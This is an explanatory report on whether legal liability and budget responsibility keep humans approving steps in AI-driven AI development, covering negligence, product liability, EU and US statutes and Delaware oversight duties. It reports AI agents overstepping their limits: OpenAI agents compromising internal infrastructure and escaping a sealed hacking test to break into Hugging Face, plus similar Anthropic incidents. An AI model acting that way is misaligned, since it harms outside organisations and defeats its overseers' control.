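# Whether liability and budget responsibility require human decision points in AI development

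## What is the argument that accountability keeps humans in AI development?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems now use those systems to help build the next ones. The systems write much of the code, run experiments and check one another's work for faults. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems improve the systems or methods that produce their successors. In its full form, an AI system would design and develop its successor without human involvement. The computer scientist I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that the first machine smarter than a human would set off an "intelligence explosion". *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) cites his remark in its account of a July 2025 workshop for company researchers, officials, academics and forecasters. The participants broadly agreed that such an explosion is possible but disagreed widely about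 how likely it is.

The argument is that the people accountable for AI development will insist on approving its main steps before they happen. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and bear its consequences. In an organisation that owns AI systems, it falls on whoever pays for a training run, the computation that produces or changes a model, and on whoever is liable for the model, meaning legally required to pay for harm it does or take punishment for it. Approval takes time, so accountability would slow recursive self-improvement even if no legislature acted. The opposing view is that competition rewards firms for removing these approvals.

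### Where people decide today

At frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, people still choose the research direction that begins each development cycle. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) studied how the company's own researchers use coding agents, which are programs that write and run code on their own, sometimes for hours. The study sorted the agents' output by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings, and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes much the same gap in the company's Claude models, which can find the method when given a goal but remain well behind skilled people at choosing the goal.

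That gap may be closing. Anthropic selected 129 moments because one of its researchers had chosen a poor next step, showed its models only the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the human's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. On another 127 moments where the human had chosen well, the model's suggestion won only about 20% of the time.

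Next, somebody has to allot computing capacity. Budget responsibility is the duty of a named person or body to answer for how an organisation spends its money and computing capacity, so it applies most directly here. Toner and colleagues count dividing up that capacity among the ordinary tasks of research scientists. A good deal of spending already happens in amounts too small and too frequent for anyone to approve individually. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 worth of computing capacity a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and the heaviest tenth were using more than $7,000 worth.

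As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. An automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can be added. Human engineers direct the work and also review it, and Anthropic says their reviewing has become a bottleneck.

People also decide when to start and stop training runs. OpenAI says that people "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems", and events in 2026 support this. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down the service on which training ran, and it halted one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that his company had delayed the main training of its next model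 from November to at least January to improve the model's security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). People also control the last step, release. Anthropic at the same time suspended the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

People keep control of the start and end of the development cycle and of the large commitments in between, while machines do more and more of the remaining work.

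### How much of the work AI systems do

It is hard to say how large "the rest" has become, because most of the figures come from the companies being measured. Anthropic's 80% counts lines of code, which are a poor measure of work. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. A later measure is meant to capture responsibility for the work. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported in September, from the company's own account, that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development. Anthropic classed none of the measured work as fully autonomous, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026).

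OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By then, its research organisation was getting 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. But the agents needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

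The one substantial outside check comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main figure, which is that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. It also found that human researchers are still in control and use the models largely as assistants, though it saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

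Even this check depends on the company's cooperation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. He accepted that outsiders would find METR's work harder to check.

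Anthropic has since gone further than its published numbers, telling prospective investors on November 10 that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy, the point at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of improvement in AI capabilities. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing's qualification that the company based this judgment on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, in writing about its newest released model, the company had said that it did not consider the threshold met, though it was uncertain. By all accounts, full recursive self-improvement has not arrived, but the human share of the work has shrunk enough that it matters a great deal which decisions humans still make, and why.

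### Approving, monitoring and setting limits

"Keeping a human in the loop" can describe very different arrangements. At a human decision point, work stops until a person with authority decides whether it continues, as when an engineer must accept a change before it enters the codebase. Under monitoring with a power to stop, work continues while somebody watches, as OpenAI's training did until the company shut it down in July. A standing limit is a bound on spending, access or action that a person sets in advance and software enforces. Work within the limit needs no further approval. OpenAI set limits of this kind when it brought its training service back with significant additional restrictions on what could run there.

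Decision points, monitoring and standing limits differ in practice when the responsible person is asleep. Work that has reached a decision point waits until morning. Monitored work continues, including anything that person would have stopped. Work under a standing limit also continues, but only until it reaches the limit. Requiring approval therefore causes a delay every time, whereas a limit takes human time when someone sets it and again when the work reaches it.

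An Anthropic experiment from April 2026 suggests how much AI agents can do after a single human decision. The company gave a group of Claude agents an open AI safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had worked on it for about a week and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, though the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. People were in the loop at the start, when they chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, but the agents designed every experiment.

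A waiting period can also slow AI development whether or not anyone has to make a decision at the end of it. Freedom Bunker reports that when Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it now waits 14 days before using that model to help develop later ones, except in safety work. Amodei wants to give people time to study the model first.

### The argument in five steps

With those distinctions in hand, the argument from accountability runs as follows.

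1. Someone must answer for what AI development costs and for the harm it does.
2. An AI system cannot answer for anything. It has no money to pay with and no career to lose.
3. Therefore a person must decide, beforehand, whether each major step goes ahead.
4. Such decisions take human time.
5. Therefore AI systems cannot improve AI systems at machine speed, and autonomous improvement slows down.

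The first two steps are hard to dispute at present. The fourth is plainly true, though how much time is a separate question. The fifth depends on the answer and on how many steps count as major. The third step does not follow from the first two, because a person or company can be held responsible for something they never approved. For example, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. *AI acts like an employee* (Collard, 2026) reports that the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements, but that a tribunal held the airline responsible in 2024. On that account, it made no difference whether an employee had approved the answer.

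Holding a person accountable for a decision does not by itself require that person to approve it first. A law might require approval, or the people who would have to pay for a mistake might expect a review beforehand to cost them less. The second reason could easily hold for a training run that uses a large part of a company's computing capacity, but fail for one of thousands of changes to its code.

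The third step is more plausible if setting a standing limit counts as deciding, since whoever sets the limit decides in advance about everything inside it. Accountability may well require a human decision in that sense. But the last two steps then become much weaker, because a decision made in one afternoon can cover months of machine work. The argument needs a sense of "decide" that is weak enough for accountability to require such decisions and strong enough for them to slow the machines down. The main question is whether any sense meets both conditions.

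### The IBM page

The inference that a machine must not make decisions because it cannot answer for them appeared earlier on a well-known typed page, usually attributed to a 1979 IBM training manual. The page reads "A computer can never be held accountable" and concludes "Therefore a computer must never make a management decision". Writers on AI often repeat the attribution, and Collard, who works for a security company, states it as fact.

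The evidence for the page's origin is thin. Willison (2025) reports in *A computer can never be held accountable* that somebody found it while going through their father's work documents, and that a flood later destroyed the original. IBM's archivists could not find a copy, but this is weak evidence against the page because branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. The earliest online appearance Willison knows of is a tweet from February 2017. The page may well be genuine, but it is not known to have been IBM policy and does not prove how the company ran its business in 1979.

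The IBM line's logic would be no better if its origin were more reliable. It has the same gap as the five-step argument, but it is a rule about what managers should allow, whereas the five-step argument is a prediction about what companies will insist on, and people often break good rules. Collard endorses the rule but recommends something milder than a ban. She proposes hard-coded limits on what an agent can do, with explicit human authorisation for high-stakes actions such as making payments or changing access controls. This combines standing limits with decision points, and the difficulty is deciding which actions belong under each.

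### The counterargument

The opposing argument is that competition will lead companies to drop human approvals, even though people will still answer for AI development. Approvals take time, and frontier developers are in a race. A company can remain answerable for its costs and harms while approving very little, provided that it sets limits and can still stop the work. Dropping an approval therefore makes the company faster at no disadvantage, unless the law or its own losses punish the omission, and its rivals do the same. Toner and colleagues expect competition to push developers to automate as rapidly as they can, even if the developers themselves dislike the effects.

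This argument also has a gap, because it assumes that an approval is not worth the wait, even though a bad training run wastes capacity that the company could have used for a good one. Anthropic's postponement is also hard to reconcile with the argument. The company accepted the delay voluntarily, although Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a field where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet in the same essay he asked Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may work on its successors, "to make sure humans stay in the loop of AI development". Critics suspect self-interest. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that such rules let incumbents shut out newer competitors. Even so, Amodei would have had less reason to ask for a law if he had expected liability and budgets to keep people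 in the loop.

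## Does liability for harm require a human to approve what an AI system does?

Liability for harm mostly does not require a human to have approved what an AI system did, so the law gives little support to the third step of the argument from accountability. Courts hold companies liable for carelessness, for selling a defective product, or for harm done by an employee. On any of these grounds, a company can owe money for something that nobody there approved. Approval still matters as evidence, because a company accused of carelessness can point to its review of a risky step. Some newer statutes require human oversight of AI, but they barely apply to developers' internal research.

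### From the machine to someone who can pay

Nobody can collect damages from an AI system, so a court has to connect what it did to a person or a company. American courts can do this without treating the system as a legal person. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of case law that judges often follow, classes a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, according to *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a survey by the law firm Dickinson Wright. In law, an agent is someone who acts on another's behalf and under their control, such as an employee or a broker. An AI agent is not an agent in this sense, so its actions count as its user's own, done with a tool.

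Dickinson Wright thinks this rule works against companies. An employer can sometimes escape liability when an employee abandons the job for private business, but a company cannot use that defense for its software. The rule also helps companies, because it spares them the liability that employers have for their employees' wrongs. When an employee carelessly injures someone in the course of their work, the employer has to pay even if it hired, trained and supervised that employee well. The employer is liable whether or not a manager approved the act, and may be liable even if a manager expressly banned it. But this liability depends on the employee having done wrong, and a tool cannot do wrong. When an AI agent does what a careless engineer might have done, the injured person has to show that the people who built or ran it were at fault, or rely on a rule that requires no fault.

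Contract law goes furthest in removing the need for human approval. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, a contract made by an "electronic agent" can bind the company using it even if no human reviewed the deal. A developer whose AI agents rented extra computing capacity without approval would probably have to pay for it.

Sometimes there is a legal agent behind the software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant argue that the vendor of an AI hiring tool was the employer's agent and could be liable for discrimination. Under that theory, the agent is the vendor, which has money to pay damages, rather than the software.

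### What a missing approval proves

Approvals matter most in negligence, which is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care. *Panel* (Keith, 2026), a report on an October discussion at the Congressional Internet Caucus, says a claimant generally has to show a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury, and a causal connection between the failure and the injury. According to the California Legislature's analysis of a 2025 AI bill, the state's general rule makes people responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property. Under such a rule, a missing approval is evidence that the company failed to take a reasonable precaution, but it is not a wrong in itself. The claimant still has to show that requiring approval was a reasonable precaution.

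American judges often weigh precautions with a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Omitting a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that holding a training run for review costs $200,000 in idle computing capacity and lowers the chance of a $1 billion accident by one in a thousand. The review prevents $1 million of expected harm, so skipping it would be careless. If the same review were applied to a code change that could do at most $10,000 of damage, it would cost more than the harm it could prevent, so skipping it would not be careless under the test. Courts seldom have such exact figures, but the test suggests that negligence law gives developers a reason to keep approvals at a few high-stakes steps and little reason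 to keep them elsewhere.

Common practice in an industry does not settle what counts as reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two barges sank in a storm because the tugs pulling them had no working radios and their crews missed the forecast. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand's court still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. If every frontier developer dropped an approval that a court thought worth keeping, none of them could escape liability just by showing that the others had done the same. This is an obstacle to the argument that competition makes it safe to drop approvals, although a court can apply this rule only after somebody has suffered harm and sued.

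Causation is harder for a claimant to prove. The claimant must show not only that nobody approved the agent's work, but also that an approver would probably have stopped it. An agent's task can look harmless when it begins and become dangerous hours later, after thousands of actions. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told a Senate subcommittee in September that the speed and volume of agents' activity often make detailed human supervision impossible, and that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). A developer could use this testimony to argue that it is unreasonable to expect approval of each action. A claimant could answer that a company unable to supervise its agents should have given them less access. If a court accepted that answer, it would be faulting the developer for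 the limits it set on the agents' access, not for a missing approval.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Jake Moffatt's bereavement-fare case against Air Canada shows how a negligence claim works when a chatbot makes the mistake. In November 2022, just after his grandmother died, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. Its answer gave passengers 90 days from the ticket's issue to apply, but it also linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the refund.

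In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means making a false statement without taking reasonable care over its accuracy. He found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling them a service. The chatbot's statement was misleading, as an Air Canada employee had already admitted by email, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for what its agents, servants or representatives told customers, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He ordered Air Canada to pay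 C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

Rivers made no finding about whether an employee had checked the chatbot's answers. Because the claim was for negligence, Air Canada could have offered evidence of checking to show that it had taken care, but it gave him no information about the nature of its chatbot. He inferred carelessness from two contradictory statements on the airline's website and its failure to explain why a customer should have trusted one over the other. An employee's approval of that particular answer would not have helped Air Canada much, since the company's own policy contradicted it. A record of regular and competent testing might have helped more.

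The decision is a weak precedent. The tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000, as the law firm Lerners notes, and neither side had a lawyer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list of legal academics, Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) regards it as an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Dickinson Wright expects American courts to reach the same result, and they may well do so for chatbots. But Air Canada's chatbot was doing the job the airline had given it, and cases in which an agent does something nobody assigned to it are harder.

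### Paying without having been careless

Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm regardless of how much care it took. Courts have traditionally applied this rule to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Whether a human approved the activity, and how carefully, does not affect whether the defendant is liable. A company may still want human approvals because it expects them to prevent accidents, but it cannot use them as a defence.

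Product liability is the form of strict liability that plaintiffs now use most against AI developers. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) pleads both strict product liability and negligence, alleging defective design and failure to warn under each. The strict liability claim depends on the product's condition, so it can succeed even if the designers were careful. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes an earlier suit of this kind over the suicide of a 23-year-old ChatGPT user. These are allegations, and American law has not fully settled whether software such as a chatbot is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), however, a federal court in Florida let product claims against a chatbot company go forward. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would classify AI systems as products.

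The lack of an approval step can matter in a product liability case if the step is missing from the product itself. For example, if an agent deletes a customer's files without asking, a jury might find it defective because a safer design would have paused for the customer's consent. This gives developers a reason to build decision points for their customers, but not to add them to their own research, since a sign-off by the developer's staff would not make the design any safer for the person who lost the files.

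Product liability also requires that the developer has supplied the product to somebody. Much of the AI that developers use to do research internally is never released, or is released only months later in a different form. Someone harmed by an unreleased model will usually have to prove negligence or rely on another statute.

### Rules that demand oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the best-known legal demand for human oversight, requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output even when evidence contradicts it), disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary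 competence, training and authority.

Nearly all of this oversight is monitoring with a power to stop the system. The Act requires human approval before action only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of suspects. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. The drafters evidently knew how to require such approval, but did not require it for other uses.

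Most of the high-risk duties were to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amending law, postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for hiring, credit scoring and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Even then, Article 14 will barely apply to AI development. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. It also exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. A developer that uses a finished model to work on its own code may fall outside both exemptions, but writing code and running experiments are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Act separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and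 reduce systemic risks, but those duties do not require a person to approve the work at any specific step.

Article 14 could affect who pays, however, through the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. The directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, but the claimant must usually prove that the product was defective. A court must presume the defect if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Once Article 14 applies, a high-risk system that nobody could stop could well trigger this presumption, and the manufacturer would then have to disprove the defect. The presumption concerns the product's design, so a lack of human sign-off inside the company would not trigger it. Only individuals can claim, mainly for injury, damaged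 property and lost data, so a company could not claim under the directive if an AI agent broke into its computers.

The European Commission's draft AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have let courts in negligence cases presume, on certain conditions, that a provider's fault had led to the harmful output. One of the faults it listed was building a high-risk system that people could not effectively oversee. The presumption would have made it easier for claimants to prove causation when an approval or other check was missing. The Commission withdrew the draft in 2025 because it foresaw no agreement, so European claimants must still rely on the negligence law of each member state.

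California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals more directly with how developers use AI internally. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to release a model or use one extensively internally. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal-use risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets.

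SB 53 assumes that somebody decides whether extensive internal use goes ahead, but it lets the developer choose who decides, what they review, and how often. One decision could cover everything a model does for months. The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, which is small compared with the cost of a frontier training run. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", but only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer has to assess that risk and say how it handles it, but running agents without supervision is not in itself a violation.

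New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, since its amendment, largely follows California's SB 53. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and it sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to receive the reports. These disclosures may make later lawsuits easier, because a court can compare what a company did with what it promised in its published framework. Like SB 53, the act does not require human approval at any stage of development.

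### The break-ins of 2026

During 2026 several developers discovered that their AI agents had entered other organisations' computer systems during testing. In the most serious case, revealed in July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records and found three unrelated examples, as Fortune (2026) reported in August. These incidents are the closest thing yet to a test of how liability works when agents act beyond their instructions.

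People at OpenAI had authorised a test of the agents' hacking ability. According to the complaint in a later lawsuit, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), they ran the test without the filters that restrain the company's released models and relied on sealing the agents off from the internet. Nobody had authorised an attack on an outside company, and OpenAI staff have said repeatedly that the AI acted in a way the company "did not intend". In the terms of the argument from accountability, a person had approved the work and set a standing limit that failed.

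The complaint also alleges that on July 5 OpenAI took offline an internal system that the agents had compromised, that it resumed the tests on July 7, and that the agents began their intrusion into Hugging Face on July 10. If those dates are right, somebody with authority presumably let the tests resume three days before the breach. That person probably did not know how much the agents could do. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had attacked an outside company until Hugging Face disclosed it. Approval from somebody so poorly informed is weak protection and would make a poor defence in court. By Keith's account, the questions raised about the incident at the October panel were whether OpenAI had isolated the agents well enough, monitored them, and reacted quickly enough once it found out.

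The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed the lawsuit against OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29. It alleges a violation of California's computer crime statute, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses another's computers. LASST invokes AB 316, a California law in force since January, to block the defence that the agents acted by themselves. The law, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading as a defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm article on Mondaq connects AB 316 with the old IBM page. On its reading, if computers cannot be accountable but make decisions anyway, accountability passes to whoever built, modified or deployed them. This inference is sounder than IBM's, and it does not require a human to have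 made the decision.

AB 316 stops defendants from blaming the AI, but the plaintiff must still prove the rest of the case. Defendants may still contest causation and foreseeability, and may argue that others were at fault. Developers will find it harder to argue that the next such incident was unforeseeable than that this one was. The word "knowingly" is a greater difficulty for LASST, because preventing OpenAI from blaming its agents does not prove that anyone at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing. LASST alleges that the company deliberately weakened its safeguards and then failed to supervise the agents with care, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. That failure to supervise would be good evidence of negligence, but less clearly evidence of knowledge.

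A statute that punishes only knowing conduct may even discourage companies from having people approve what an AI system does. A manager who reads an agent's plan and lets it proceed has the knowledge a prosecutor must prove, while a company that lets its agents run unobserved can truthfully say that nobody knew. American courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, so a company cannot safely deliberately avoid finding out, but ordinary inattention usually doesn't count. The law firm Dickinson Wright observes that hacking laws are hard to apply to a company that had no idea what its agent was doing.

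LASST's case may fail before a court reaches any of this, because the group sued under California's unfair competition law, which requires it to show an injury of its own. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that, as far as LASST knows, no autonomous agent has hacked it. LASST instead claims as its injury the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

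The Florida Attorney General is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices, in a case that began in June. In September the state asked for a temporary injunction that would, among other things, forbid OpenAI to develop new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. If a judge granted it, the lawsuit would create a human decision point in AI development, with the decision made by someone outside OpenAI. OpenAI would then be adding the decision point because a court ordered it to, rather than because it expected to pay damages otherwise.

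Very little money seems to have changed hands over the Hugging Face breach. Hugging Face had to contain the attack itself, and used an AI model on its own machines to review more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions, according to TechSpot. It did not sue. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI to publish the agents' records and commit $100 million worth of computing power to help Hugging Face's users build defences. LASST seeks an injunction and legal fees but no damages. OpenAI has accounted for the incident in public reports, to its critics and now in court, and the shutdown and pause in training delayed its work. But if developers decide how much of an AI system's work to approve based on what they expect to pay victims, this case gives them little reason to approve more.

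### A federal bill, and the terms of service

On October 1, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would extend the federal hacking statute to AI agents. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, an operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop violations. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes the bill as already introduced, but it had not become law by November 9, when Dickinson Wright was still discussing what would happen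 "if it passes". President Trump has repeatedly rejected new regulation of AI.

Under the words "had reason to know", a developer would gain little by staying ignorant. After the incidents of 2026, every frontier developer has reason to know that its agents can hack. Developers would therefore need reasonable safeguards, which is close to the ordinary standard of negligence. Human approval could be one of these safeguards, but so could isolation, restricted access and automatic monitoring. Hawley put the principle more strictly when he told the Senate subcommittee that companies that make faulty products have to pay for the harm. Yet the legislation he outlined in September concerned agents that companies design "in a reckless fashion", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. A careful developer whose agent broke into a bank would probably escape liability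 under the bill but would have to pay under strict liability. Hawley makes only the modest and plausible prediction that developers who expect liability will "pay a little bit more attention" to how they develop and train their models.

AI companies are using contracts to shift the cost of harm to their customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest providers, which it does not name, has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" when its AI makes a mistake. A contract binds only the parties to it, so a third party whose systems the agent damages can still sue the provider, though the provider may be able to recover the money from its customer if the terms allow it. Such terms give customers more reason to check what an agent does and give the provider less.

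Contract terms that shift losses to customers do not protect a developer that uses agents to build its own next model, because it is both developer and operator and no customer has agreed to bear the loss. In this respect, it is more exposed to claims from third parties than a company that sells the same agents to others. It can respond by having people approve more of the agents' work, by giving the agents less access, or by buying insurance and carrying on. Any combination of these satisfies negligence law if a court later finds it reasonable.

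## Must directors and budget holders approve what AI systems do and spend?

Directors and budget holders mostly do not have to approve what AI systems do and spend. Company law requires directors to make sure they will hear about the gravest risks, and financial rules require managers to authorise spending and keep track of it. A company can meet both duties while machines make nearly all the individual decisions. Approval becomes necessary when a single commitment is so large that only the company's leaders have authority to make it, and a frontier training run can easily be that large.

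### The duty of oversight

People harmed by an AI system will usually sue the company. Directors owe their duties to the company, and if the board will not sue its own members, a shareholder can sometimes do so on the company's behalf. This is called a derivative suit, and any damages go to the company. Most of the leading American developers are Delaware companies, so Delaware's courts decide what duties their directors owe.

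Chancellor William Allen wrote in *In re Caremark* (1996) that Delaware law requires a board to authorise only a company's most significant acts, such as mergers, changes in capital structure and the appointment of a chief executive. Shareholders of Caremark, a health-care company, had argued that its directors should have known about illegal payments for patient referrals. A 1963 decision had said that directors need not set up "a corporate system of espionage" without cause for suspicion. Allen read that decision narrowly, reasoning that directors may leave decisions to others but must try in good faith to ensure that important information reaches them.

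The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this reasoning ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter*. Justice Randy Holland (2006) described two ways for directors to breach the duty of oversight. They can utterly fail to set up any system of reporting or control, or they can set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it, so that they never learn of problems that need their attention. Either way, a shareholder has to show that the directors knew they were not doing their duty.

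The directors in *Stone* ran AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its employees failed to report suspicious transactions. Everyone agreed in hindsight that the bank's controls were inadequate, but the directors still won because they had an officer in charge of the anti-money-laundering rules, a compliance department of nineteen people, and a board committee that reviewed the programme every quarter. No director had approved the accounts that the fraudsters used, and the court did not suggest that one should have.

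How much has to reach the board depends on the business. Blue Bell Creameries makes little besides ice cream, and in 2015 a listeria outbreak traced to its products killed three people. Managers had received warnings, but the board had no committee on food safety, no schedule for discussing it, and no rule requiring managers to report on it. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's suit go ahead. It called food safety "essential and mission critical" for Blue Bell and held that a board must make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's central compliance risks. Blue Bell's nominal compliance with food regulations did not help the directors, because it showed only what managers were doing. The court left the design of a monitoring system to the board and said it was not judging how well such a system worked.

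By the same reasoning, a company that sells only AI models should treat control of those models as mission critical, and its board would be unwise to rely on hearing about a loss of control by chance. But *Marchand* requires a system of reporting, and a board that reads a serious report every quarter has one, no matter how many changes the models make to the company's code between meetings.

Officers run the company between those meetings, and they owe a duty of oversight too. Millard, Frank and colleagues report in *Court of Chancery Declines to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ Derivative Claims* that McDonald's shareholders accused David Fairhurst, the company's global head of personnel, of consciously ignoring signs of endemic sexual harassment. In *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that officers owe the duty within the areas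 they run, so Fairhurst had to look for such problems and pass serious warnings upward. The court later dismissed the claim against him on procedural grounds, in its *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1*, because the shareholders had not first asked the board to sue him.

At an AI developer, the officer most exposed to liability would probably be the head of research, who is likely to hear before any director that a training system is misbehaving. The duty gives that officer a reason to investigate and report the problem, and perhaps to stop the work, but it does not require anyone to approve the work beforehand.

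### Why these claims usually fail

Shareholders of the software company SolarWinds also lost their case, although the facts were much worse for the directors than in AmSouth's. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in the company's software updates, affecting up to 18,000 customers. An insecure password, "solarwinds123", had been in use for at least two years. The full board never discussed cybersecurity in the 26 months between the company's return to the stock market and the discovery of the attack.

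In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund, et al. v. Mike Bingle, et al* (2022), Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock accepted that cybersecurity is mission critical for companies that provide online services. But he dismissed the claim against SolarWinds' directors because the shareholders had not shown bad faith. The board had assigned cybersecurity to two committees, one of which had received a briefing, and nobody had told the directors about the company's weak password. Their inattention looked careless, but SolarWinds' charter, like most, protected directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross carelessness. To hold them liable, the shareholders needed to show that the directors had knowingly neglected their duties. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal.

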